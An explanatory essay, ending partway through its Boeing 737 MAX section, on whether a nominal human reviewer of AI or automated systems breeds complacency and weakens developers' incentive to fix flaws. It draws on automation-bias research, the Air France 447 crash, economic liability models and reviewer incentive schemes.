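# Human review of AI systems as a source of complacency: whether a reviewer's presence weakens the developer's incentive to fix flaws

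## The argument that a human reviewer can make a system less safe

Many organisations use AI systems on the understanding that a person will check the output. Critics argue that a weak check can do more harm than none, because it keeps a faulty system in use. In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office buys a model that reads claimants' bank records and decides who must pay money back. The model misjudges people whose wages vary from month to month, and 5% of its decisions are wrong. The supplier and the office both know this, but the office uses the model anyway because a clerk signs off each decision. The clerk has about two minutes for each of the day's 200 decisions and sees the model's conclusion but not the records behind it. She catches one of the day's ten errors, and nine households get a demand for money they do not owe. Without a clerk, the office would have refused the model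 until the supplier cut the error rate to 1%, and two households a day would have received a false demand.

Much depends on that last sentence. If the office would have bought the model anyway and run it unchecked, ten false demands would have gone out each day, and the clerk is an improvement. The argument is always about what developers and buyers would have done without a reviewer to point to, which is the hardest thing to observe.

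### Terms and claims

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve, or can correct, a system's output before or while it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses narrower categories: a person is "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and look at aggregate performance. The usual sense is broader and covers both approving and monitoring, so it includes pilots and drivers as well as clerks. The reviewer checks the output, the developer builds the system, and the deployer puts it to use, though one company may be both developer and deployer. The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, which is 10% in the clerk's case.

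The critics' argument contains four claims, which people often run together.

1. People count the reviewer as a safeguard. An engineer, regulator or buyer rates the system as less risky because somebody is there to step in, and that reduction is the credit for human intervention. Hazard analyses, certification rules or purchasing files that grant such a credit would support the claim. Files that rate the system as though nobody were watching would count against it.
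2. The developer therefore does less to correct the system. Good evidence would be a comparison of similar products with and without a reviewer, or internal records in which engineers left a known fault alone and gave the reviewer as their reason. The claim fails if developers repair supervised systems just as fast, or faster, perhaps because reviewers' corrections reach them as fault reports.
3. The reviewer defers to the system. Experimenters can test this directly by planting errors and measuring the detection rate. A rate near 100% under ordinary working conditions would refute it.
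4. Blame falls on the reviewer, and this takes away the pressure to fix the system. The evidence has to come in two parts: press coverage, verdicts or surveys that put the fault on the reviewer, and then a developer who leaves the system as it was. A court that holds the manufacturer responsible, or a prompt recall, would count against it.

Any of these can hold without the others. A certification rule may give credit to a reviewer who deserves it. People may defer to a chatbot that nobody ever rated as supervised. The developer's neglect does not depend on the reviewer's deference. A developer might spend less on accuracy because reviewers are so good at catching errors, while one who knows that reviewers miss most errors, and who will have to pay for the harm, has a reason to spend more. Newspapers may blame a pilot for a fault that the manufacturer was already repairing. Review makes a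 system less safe overall only if the developer's neglect adds more errors than the reviewer removes. Deference makes that more likely, and blame would explain why the situation lasts.

### Watching for rare failures

The claim about deference is the oldest part of the argument and comes from research on industrial plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and gets the new job of monitoring the machine as it does the rest.

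People do that job badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose equipment has worked for a long time will not be looking. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The clerk can likewise sign something without taking in what it says.

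Taking over from an automated system is no easier than monitoring it. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators need time to learn the plant's current state. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who must step in within seconds can't do that. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

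Bainbridge's most far-reaching point is that if a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people do, a person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The person can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable, and has no sound basis for doing so where human judgement was inadequate to begin with. She called checking the computer in this way "an impossible task".

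It is uncertain how far this applies to a clerk or a doctor reading a model's output. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, mostly of processes that keep running while the operator thinks, and she noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A reviewer with a case file can stop and read it, if the employer allows the time. Her point about judging whether a result is acceptable still applies, because it concerns what the reviewer can know rather than how fast the reviewer must act.

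Later researchers named two ways the checking goes wrong. Automation complacency is the decline of a person's monitoring when a system usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that attention links them. They found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Giving less attention to a reliable machine is a fairly sensible choice for a busy operator until the machine fails. Bias depends on a similar process, in which a person who has the machine's answer looks less hard at the evidence that would contradict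 it.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested both complacency and automation bias in an experiment. People used a decision aid that worked correctly many times before failing for the first time, either by giving wrong advice (a test of bias) or by giving none (a test of complacency). In a workplace the two failures call for different remedies, because a reviewer can at least compare wrong advice with the evidence but has nothing to question when the aid gives no advice.

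Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent bias, so a deployer who responds to missed errors by telling reviewers to be more careful is relying on a measure with a poor record. Adding a second reviewer is no sure protection either, because bias affected teams as well as individuals. The review does offer some hope, because it traces both problems to an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine, and an employer can change parts of the situation such as workload.

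### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

None of this research covers what happens after the reviewer has missed something, which is the subject of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, posted a preprint of the article in April 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

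One of her two main cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so it switched off, and the flight computer dropped into a mode called Alternate Law. In that mode, the computer no longer overrides commands that would make the aircraft stall, which means losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

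The two co-pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbus aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and kept pulling after a voice warned of a stall, although the remedy for a stall is to push the nose down. The other pilot pushed forward, but neither could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The wings' angle to the air, which should have been about 3 degrees, climbed past 23 and eventually reached 41, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

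French investigators listed both the aircraft and the crew among the causes of the Air France 447 crash. In their account, quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the sequence began with inconsistent airspeed readings, probably caused by ice, followed by "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path." Elish found that American news outlets put the pilots in the headlines. A CNN story did not mention until its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was starting to replace the pitot tubes.

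Elish thought the certification rules encouraged this reading. Under those rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. The standard therefore counts the pilot's intervention toward the system's safety. If the autopilot hands over as specified and the aircraft crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be blamed for malfunctioning.

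The history of the tubes is less clear evidence that developers relax. An Associated Press investigation, cited in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (AP, 2026), found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of tube since at least 2002. Modifications began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and the European regulator had confirmed how severe the failure was but decided not to make the change mandatory. One would expect such a slow repair if everyone assumed that pilots could cope, but also if cost delayed it or people misjudged the danger.

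In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reported. The presiding judge said that the lower court, which acquitted both companies in 2023, had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, and that the companies could have avoided the crash had they grasped how serious the failure was. Both companies had blamed pilot error throughout, and both said they would appeal. The pilots did not absorb the blame permanently, but it took 17 years for a court to hold the companies responsible. Each was fined €225,000, the legal maximum, which is tiny for firms of that size, though the conviction may also damage their reputations.

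Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame and expressly left legal liability aside, so the verdict does not refute her. She also gave a counterexample in which blame went to the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a software error made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had established the cause before the accidents became public. She expected crumple zones to form soon after a much-publicised accident, when an operator had been visibly present and had seemed able to act.

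### Nominal and effective review

The case for keeping a person involved is strong, and the critics grant much of it. A reviewer may have context that the model lacks. For example, the benefits clerk may know that a claimant's employer has just closed. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) records the hope that people will be better at weighing ethical considerations and following social norms. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper after four decades, calls human variability "an indispensable asset", without which few engineered solutions would work. A person can also stop a harmful output before it takes effect. Unlike a machine, a person can answer for a decision, which Elish accepted as a reasonable ground for holding people to account. She added that highly automated aviation has become much safer over the decades with pilots still aboard, and Flight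 447 does not show that airliners would be safer without them.

Critics object to nominal review, which exists on paper but rarely catches errors because reviewers lack time, information, skill or authority. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "fictional human oversight" and describe organisations that keep the reviewer but lose the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. It warns that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to check or when the output reads fluently. Fluency is a particular problem with language models because their wrong answers can be as fluent as their correct ones.

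In Elish's other main case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse because they had the authority to override the automatic system but not the information they needed to use it well. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full throughout the accident, they shut off the emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor.

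Whether a reviewer makes the public safer depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Suppose that all errors do equal harm and that the reviewer adds none. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the public is better off unless the developer, relying on that reviewer, lets errors grow more than tenfold. If the reviewer catches only 10%, an increase of about 11% cancels the benefit. In the benefits office, the error rate was five times what it would otherwise have been, so the clerk would have had to catch eight of the ten daily errors just to match the corrected model.

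To do this calculation, a deployer needs to know the detection rate, which a reviewer's presence does not reveal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), drawing on Ben Green's 2022 critique of human oversight, warns that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control. It adds that compliance criteria for oversight are hard to turn into tests. Experiments provide some figures, which Kasneci and Kasneci interpret as showing that users often accept incorrect recommendations. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that most such studies use artificial checking tasks and that much of the remaining literature is conceptual. A rate measured in a laboratory may be too high or too low for a particular office, depending on how many files the clerk has to check and whether she can open the bank records.

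## An economic model: how a checking user changes what a developer spends on accuracy

The claim that a developer does less to correct a system when somebody checks its output is largely about money. A developer will presumably stop paying for accuracy once the next improvement costs more than it earns or saves. A reviewer who catches most of the errors reduces what an improvement saves.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model this reasoning formally in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. They wanted to know whether the developer or the user should pay when the user relies on a false AI output and harms somebody else. The answer depends partly on how each liability rule affects the developer's spending on accuracy. They proved their results from assumptions about profit-seeking developers and rational users, and observed no firms. The model is still useful because it shows what has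 to be true for a reviewer to weaken the developer's incentive.

### The players and their moves

The user, who might be a doctor, lawyer or architect, chooses between a safe act, such as prescribing an established drug, and a risky one, such as surgery. The safe act earns her nothing and harms nobody. The risky act earns her V, but with probability q circumstances are bad and it does harm H, which is larger than V, to somebody else. When harm occurs, she also suffers a loss d, which represents damage to her reputation and how much she minds hurting people. De Chiara and colleagues mostly consider risky acts so dangerous that she should not choose them based only on what she already knows.

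An AI system can give her more information. Its accuracy, p, is the probability that it works from correct information, in which case its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is right only half the time, by chance. A system with an accuracy of 0.5 therefore gives the right recommendation 75% of the time.

If the system recommends the risky act, the user can check the recommendation at a cost k. If the recommendation is a hallucination, the check exposes it with probability m, the detection rate, and she can then choose the safe act. Checking is assumed never to lead her to reject a sound recommendation. This assumption is generous to reviewers, since the operators at Three Mile Island did harm by overriding an automatic system.

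Harm therefore occurs only if circumstances are bad, the system hallucinates, the coin toss selects the risky act and no check exposes the hallucination. The probability of harm is q(1−p)/2 if the user does not check and q(1−p)(1−m)/2 if she does.

The developer first decides how much to spend on raising accuracy above a baseline. Everyone knows the baseline because it reflects the general state of the technology, but nobody outside the firm sees the spending or the resulting accuracy. The developer also sets a price. The user sees the price, forms an expectation about the accuracy and decides whether to buy. If she buys, she receives a recommendation, decides whether to check it, and then acts.

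She is therefore both deployer and reviewer, so the model doesn't include a separate employer like the benefits office, which gave its clerk two minutes per decision.

De Chiara and colleagues compare two main rules. Under operator liability, the user compensates the victim. Under developer liability, the developer does, but only if the user followed the system's recommendation. A user who takes the risky action against the system's advice pays for the harm under either rule.

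### What the developer spends

De Chiara and colleagues show in Remark 3 that the developer spends nothing on accuracy when the user is liable. The user cannot see the system's actual accuracy, so the price depends on the accuracy she expects. A developer that spends more than she expects gets no higher price for its system, and because it is not liable, it saves nothing on compensation. She foresees this and pays only what a baseline system is worth to her.

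In this case, the developer would spend nothing on accuracy whether the reviewer caught most errors or hardly any, because hidden accuracy and freedom from liability are enough to remove the incentive. So finding a neglected system that has a reviewer doesn't show that the reviewer caused the neglect.

A liable developer has a reason to spend on accuracy, because each gain reduces the compensation it expects to pay. By Lemma 1, if the user does not check, the developer raises accuracy until the marginal cost of accuracy reaches qH/2. If she does check, the developer stops when that cost reaches (1−m)qH/2, because she would have caught a share m of the hallucinations anyway. If she catches 80% of them, for example, the developer's reward for improving the system falls by 80%.

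A worked example shows how this can affect the public. It uses q = 0.3, H = 20 and m = 0.8, the values in a numerical illustration by De Chiara and colleagues. It also assumes that baseline accuracy is 0.5, that raising accuracy costs 5 × (gain in accuracy)², and that the user either always checks or never does, perhaps because of her employer's rules.

With this cost function, the marginal cost of improving accuracy is 10 times the gain so far. If nobody checks, the developer stops where the marginal cost equals 0.3 × 20 / 2, or 3. The gain is 0.3, accuracy rises to 0.80, and harm occurs in 0.3 × 0.2 / 2, or 3%, of cases. If the developer expects a reviewer who catches 80% of hallucinations, it stops where the marginal cost equals 0.6, so the gain is only 0.06 and accuracy reaches 0.56. The developer spends one twenty-fifth as much and sells a much less accurate system, but the reviewer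 catches enough hallucinations to reduce harm from 3% to 1.3% of cases.

That holds only if the reviewer is as good as the developer expects. If she actually catches 10% of errors, harm occurs in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate without a reviewer. She has to catch about 55% to bring harm down to that rate.

| Detection rate the developer expects | Actual detection rate | Accuracy of the system | Cases that end in harm |
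|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 0.80 | 3.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.56 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 55% | 0.56 | 3.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.56 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.77 | 3.1% |

De Chiara and colleagues assume that everybody's expectations are correct and that the cost of accuracy rises without limit as a system approaches perfection. This example departs from both assumptions, because the developer overestimates the reviewer and the cost, 5 × (gain)², stays finite. The developer's mistake matters far more than the shape of the cost function at these accuracy levels. A developer who knows that the reviewer catches only 10% of hallucinations raises accuracy to 0.77, and harm is barely higher than with no reviewer. With correct expectations and this cost function, a reviewer makes the public less safe only if her detection rate is below a third, and then by at most an eighth of a percentage point. Nearly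 all the damage in the fourth row comes from the developer overestimating how many hallucinations the reviewer catches.

A reviewer can do a lot of damage even when the developer rates them correctly. If accuracy were cheaper, at 3.125 × (gain)², an unchecked developer would raise it to 0.98, and harm would occur in only 0.3% of cases. With a correctly rated reviewer who catches half of all hallucinations, accuracy would fall to 0.74 and harm would rise to about 2%. A decent reviewer can therefore do the most harm where errors would have been cheap to fix. Real systems probably get harder to improve as they near perfection, as De Chiara and colleagues assume, which would weaken the effect.

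By an economist's standards, the second developer has still done nothing wrong, because it saves more on accuracy than it pays in additional compensation. De Chiara and colleagues judge outcomes by total gains minus total costs, including harm, so a cheaper system with more victims can be better by their measure. Someone who cares mainly about the number of people harmed, or who doubts that compensation makes up for a wrong diagnosis, will disagree.

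A liable developer that overestimates how many errors the reviewer catches has good reason to discover its mistake, because it pays more compensation than it planned for, four and a half times as much in the fourth row of the table. But it discovers the mistake this way only if victims make claims and those claims reach it. If everyone blames the reviewer, the developer can go on believing that she catches 80% of errors.

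### Better checking and worse systems

In the paper, unlike in the worked example, the user decides whether to check, which creates another way for accuracy to fall. If a system is accurate enough, checking it isn't worth her time. A liable developer may therefore have a choice between a very accurate system that nobody checks and a cheaper, less accurate one that users check. The better users are at checking, the more attractive the cheaper system becomes, because the developer pays for fewer of its errors. Once the detection rate is high enough, the developer switches to the cheaper system, and accuracy drops abruptly.

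De Chiara and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that this drop can be inefficient. The user cannot see how accurate the system is, so she will not pay more for a more accurate one. The developer therefore weighs its spending against its own liability and ignores the user's benefits from accuracy, which are better recommendations and not having to check them. Some reduction in accuracy would be sensible when a skilled reviewer is at hand, but any further reduction is inefficient if the user loses more from it than the developer saves.

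The proposition shows that this may happen, but only if the developer is liable and the user still cares enough about her reputation to check. In Remark 2, De Chiara and colleagues show that when the developer is liable, a user with little reputation to lose follows a recommendation to take the risk without checking it. The values in their illustration describe such a user. She would check only if somebody made her, so the worked example had to treat her behaviour as fixed.

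In the model, general progress in the technology can also leave the developer and user jointly worse off if the baseline improves just enough that users stop checking while the system still makes errors worth catching.

Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a different model in which workers divide their limited time among projects and an AI system helps with each. A more capable system always improves joint performance if workers judge it correctly. But if they overrate it, they cut their effort so sharply that, over some range, a more capable system lowers joint performance. The public may then benefit little even if the developer improves the system.

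### Who should be liable

When the user is liable, she checks as much as she should, but the developer of the system she buys has spent nothing on accuracy. Making the developer liable leads it to spend something, though less than would be ideal, and the user may then stop checking. De Chiara and colleagues add that a user who cares about her reputation may avoid a useful system altogether if the developer is liable, because she knows she will not bother to check.

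Under Proposition 2, operator liability can still be the better rule only if checking is worth its cost and the baseline accuracy lies in a middle range. Nobody uses the system if the baseline is very low, and even a liable user doesn't check if it is very high. Developer liability is better from some point within the middle range upwards. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the formulas imply that a liable user checks when accuracy is between about 0.14 and 0.89, and that developer liability becomes the better rule at a baseline of about 0.65. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

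In the worked example, harm under operator liability depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. With accuracy stuck at 0.5, harm occurs in 1.5% of cases if the user catches 80% of hallucinations, which is half the rate of the more accurate system that nobody checks. If she catches only 10%, harm occurs in nearly 7% of cases.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise, in which the user is liable unless she checks and the developer is liable if she does. This rule sometimes achieves both vigilance and accuracy, but it also leads to too much checking. If a court can verify that she checked but not what she found, and she has little reputation to lose, she may check only to shift liability to the developer, then take the risky act even when the check has exposed a hallucination. In this model, the nominal review that critics describe is a rational response to a rule that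 rewards the act of reviewing, and it can occur without fatigue or bias.

### If buyers can see how accurate a system is

The argument for making the developer liable depends heavily on users being unable to observe a system's accuracy. In Remark 5, De Chiara and colleagues show that if accuracy is public, operator liability gives both sides the right incentives. A user who must pay for harm will pay more for a system that causes less of it, so the developer earns back what it spends on accuracy. Publishing credible error rates might therefore restore the developer's incentive while a reviewer stays in place. De Chiara and colleagues think hidden accuracy is the realistic assumption, because firms keep their training data and system designs secret. But a large buyer can sometimes test a system on its own cases, so the degree to which accuracy is hidden presumably varies by market.

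A developer can also restore the incentive by volunteering to cover claims against its users. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise in September 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software generates. They suggest such a promise could commit Microsoft to spending more on avoiding infringement, since it would bear the cost.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) assumes a market in which the price does respond to accuracy. Its user makes an effort to learn something the AI does not know, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment, rather than checking the AI's prediction. If she judges the system's accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is optimal, because she makes the right effort and the manufacturer chooses the right accuracy, which it can charge for.

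That result can fail if the user overrates the system, which is how Obidzinski and Oytana represent automation bias. She then makes too little effort, however the law divides the liability. If her estimate of the system's accuracy rises more slowly than its true accuracy, she undervalues improvements and the manufacturer makes too few of them, while a faster rise leads it to make too many.

Obidzinski and Oytana find that shifting some liability to the manufacturer does not always help. A partly liable manufacturer knows that the user will check a more accurate system less carefully, and that the manufacturer will have to pay for part of the harm her mistakes cause. It therefore has some reason to hold accuracy down. Developers might in principle leave a system less accurate than it could be to keep the reviewer alert, which is nearly the opposite of the complacency that critics describe.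 It is unclear whether any manufacturer has reasoned this way.

*Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024), by the same two economists, illustrates the trade-off with a numerical example. A manufacturer can build a car system that needs the driver to intervene in 60% of situations, at a development cost of 5, or one that needs the driver in 20%, at a cost of 25. Each intervention costs the driver 40. The expected harm per intervention is 20 with the simpler system and 30 with the better one, because a driver who rarely has to act is less attentive. The total cost to society is 41 with the simpler system, 39 with the better one and 50 with an ordinary car.

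If drivers bear all the harm and the manufacturer sets a price that every driver will accept, it earns 11 from the simpler system and 7 from the better one, so it builds the simpler one. If the manufacturer bears the harm, it loses 1 on the simpler system and earns 1 on the better one, so it builds the better one. However, it could then earn 2 by raising the price and selling only to the 75% of drivers who understand their own inattention. The rest would go without a system that, in this example, is better than none, so making the manufacturer liable may slow the spread of a useful technology.

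### Liability that depends on the reviewer's care

Liability can also depend on whether the reviewer was careful. In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose "manufacturer residual liability" for robots that a person operates or monitors. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect in the usual legal sense. They prove that this rule gives operators and victims the right incentives to take care and the manufacturer the right incentive to spend on research.

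Their result holds even if buyers cannot tell how safe a robot is. A manufacturer's costs include the compensation it expects to pay, so in a competitive market more dangerous robots are more expensive. But the rule encourages careful operators to use robots too much, because they pay for none of the accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could correct this by charging for use, such as per mile or per operation.

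The manufacturer's incentive to improve the robot depends heavily on where courts set the standard of care. In the equations, a manufacturer pays no compensation if the operator fell short of that standard. Guerra and colleagues therefore expect manufacturers to collect evidence against operators, and they welcome this because the prospect keeps operators careful. They assume that courts set the standard at the efficient level. If courts instead required more vigilance than people can sustain, such as hours of attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens, operators would keep falling short and the manufacturer would have little reason to improve the robot. The rule would then produce something close to Elish's moral crumple zone, with the manufacturer's records used as evidence against the operator.

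### What it costs to keep a reviewer alert

All of these rules work better with a vigilant reviewer, but organisations have to pay for that vigilance. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which an organisation has to pay people more to check a system properly as the system becomes more reliable. When the system is reliable, a reviewer whose pay depends on accurate results can approve everything and nearly always be right. A summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, produced partly by an AI tool, lists three ways a rational organisation might respond. It might delay adopting the better system, run it without effective oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

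Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. They consider reviewers who choose how hard to work and whose effort the employer can't see. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, then as the system's error rate falls, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in inverse proportion to that rate.

In their simplest case, the detection rate equals the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1, and effort costs her half its square. To get her to catch half of the errors, an employer must offer 5 for each correct result if the system errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1% of the time and 500 if it errs 0.1% of the time, although the effort costs her only 0.125. The employer could in theory take most of the money back through an entry fee, but Yin and colleagues rule out negative pay, as most workplaces would.

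Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that rewards accurate results, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, the cost of sustaining effort still grows without limit as errors become rarer, though more elaborate rules may slow the growth. An ordinary spot check can hardly distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, because the system's results were mostly correct to begin with.

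Their remedy is for the employer to make the system give a wrong answer in a small, random share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however rare natural errors are. In the same simple case, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 per correction leads her to catch half of all errors, at an average cost of 0.25 per task. The accuracy-based scheme costs about 50 per task when the system errs 1% of the time.

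A deployer could also use planted errors to measure its reviewers' detection rate, at least for the kinds of error it plants. The developer in the worked example got this rate wrong. It is hard to plant errors that reviewers can't recognise as tests. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the system's output slightly or reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past. Both methods are practical in data labelling, the application they have in mind, and perhaps in an office that handles written files, but planting steering errors in cars on public roads would be dangerous.

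Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data and report that it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 70% to 80%. They assumed a relationship between pay and effort rather than observing one, so the savings are weak evidence of how well real reviewers would respond to planted errors.

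## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots counted as the safeguard against a faulty control system

The software behind the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, was not AI but conventional flight-control software that followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The case is useful because investigators obtained Boeing's safety analysis, test results and internal emails, which outsiders seldom see. These records show how Boeing included an expected pilot response in its safety analysis, and what the analysis then allowed Boeing to leave out.

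### A control system that read one sensor

Boeing fitted the MAX, the latest version of an airliner first certified in 1967, with larger engines to save fuel. Tests showed that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already high. Boeing addressed this partly by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

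According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (ASR-19-01), MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

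Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS read only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down in an aircraft that was flying normally. Such sensors do fail, partly because birds and airport equipment hit them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

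MCAS became more powerful late in development. At first it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, Boeing let MCAS act at low speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at those speeds.

### How a severity rating sets the safeguards

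A manufacturer seeking certification lists the ways each system can fail and rates how severe each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure must be. The table gives the limits engineers customarily use and shows where the MCAS failures fell.

| Rating | Highest acceptable frequency, per flight hour | MCAS failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | MCAS stops working |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | False activation in normal flight |
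| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | False activation outside normal flight conditions |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | False activation when the pilot takes over 10 seconds to react (a Boeing test pilot's judgement) |

The House committee also quotes FAA guidance that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophic failure. A catastrophic rating would therefore have required some protection against one bad sensor.

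Engineers rate a failure's severity on the assumption that the crew responds. A false activation that could cause a crash is rated only "major" if the pilot promptly corrects it, because the result is then just extra work. This credit for human intervention is large, since a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. If false activations occurred as often as a major rating permits, crashes would exceed the catastrophic limit once pilots mishandled more than one in 10,000 of them. Nobody could have checked whether pilots were that reliable. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a given design.

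Boeing made a second allowance for flight outside normal conditions, where it rated a false activation "hazardous". It multiplied the probability of a fault by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions at the time, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, calls this a non-standard way of showing compliance.

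### The four-second assumption

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a malfunction, often one second for recognising it and three for reacting. The delay is meant to account for airline pilots, who, unlike test pilots, don't know the malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers appeared to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that an airline pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

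MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would move it a little over one degree in four seconds. The reasoning was that a pilot should have no trouble overcoming that. At the same rate, MCAS would reach its full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have to counteract the full movement.

The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Equipment has since become more reliable, which gives crews less reason to watch it. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer reaction times, even for malfunctions the pilots expected.

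Boeing tested pilots' responses to false activations in a simulator, including one in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. But the tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the failure of a sensor. The NTSB pointed out that a false sensor reading also sets off warnings. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts indicate that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The simulator pilots got none of these warnings, so they had an easier problem to diagnose than an airline crew would.

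Boeing told the NTSB that it had rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight "major" because pilots would readily recognise it, could return the aircraft to level flight, and would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser kept moving. That procedure includes switching off electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* lists the four-second response among the factors behind the rating. Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, since the crew would restore the trim after each. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and the rating stayed the same.

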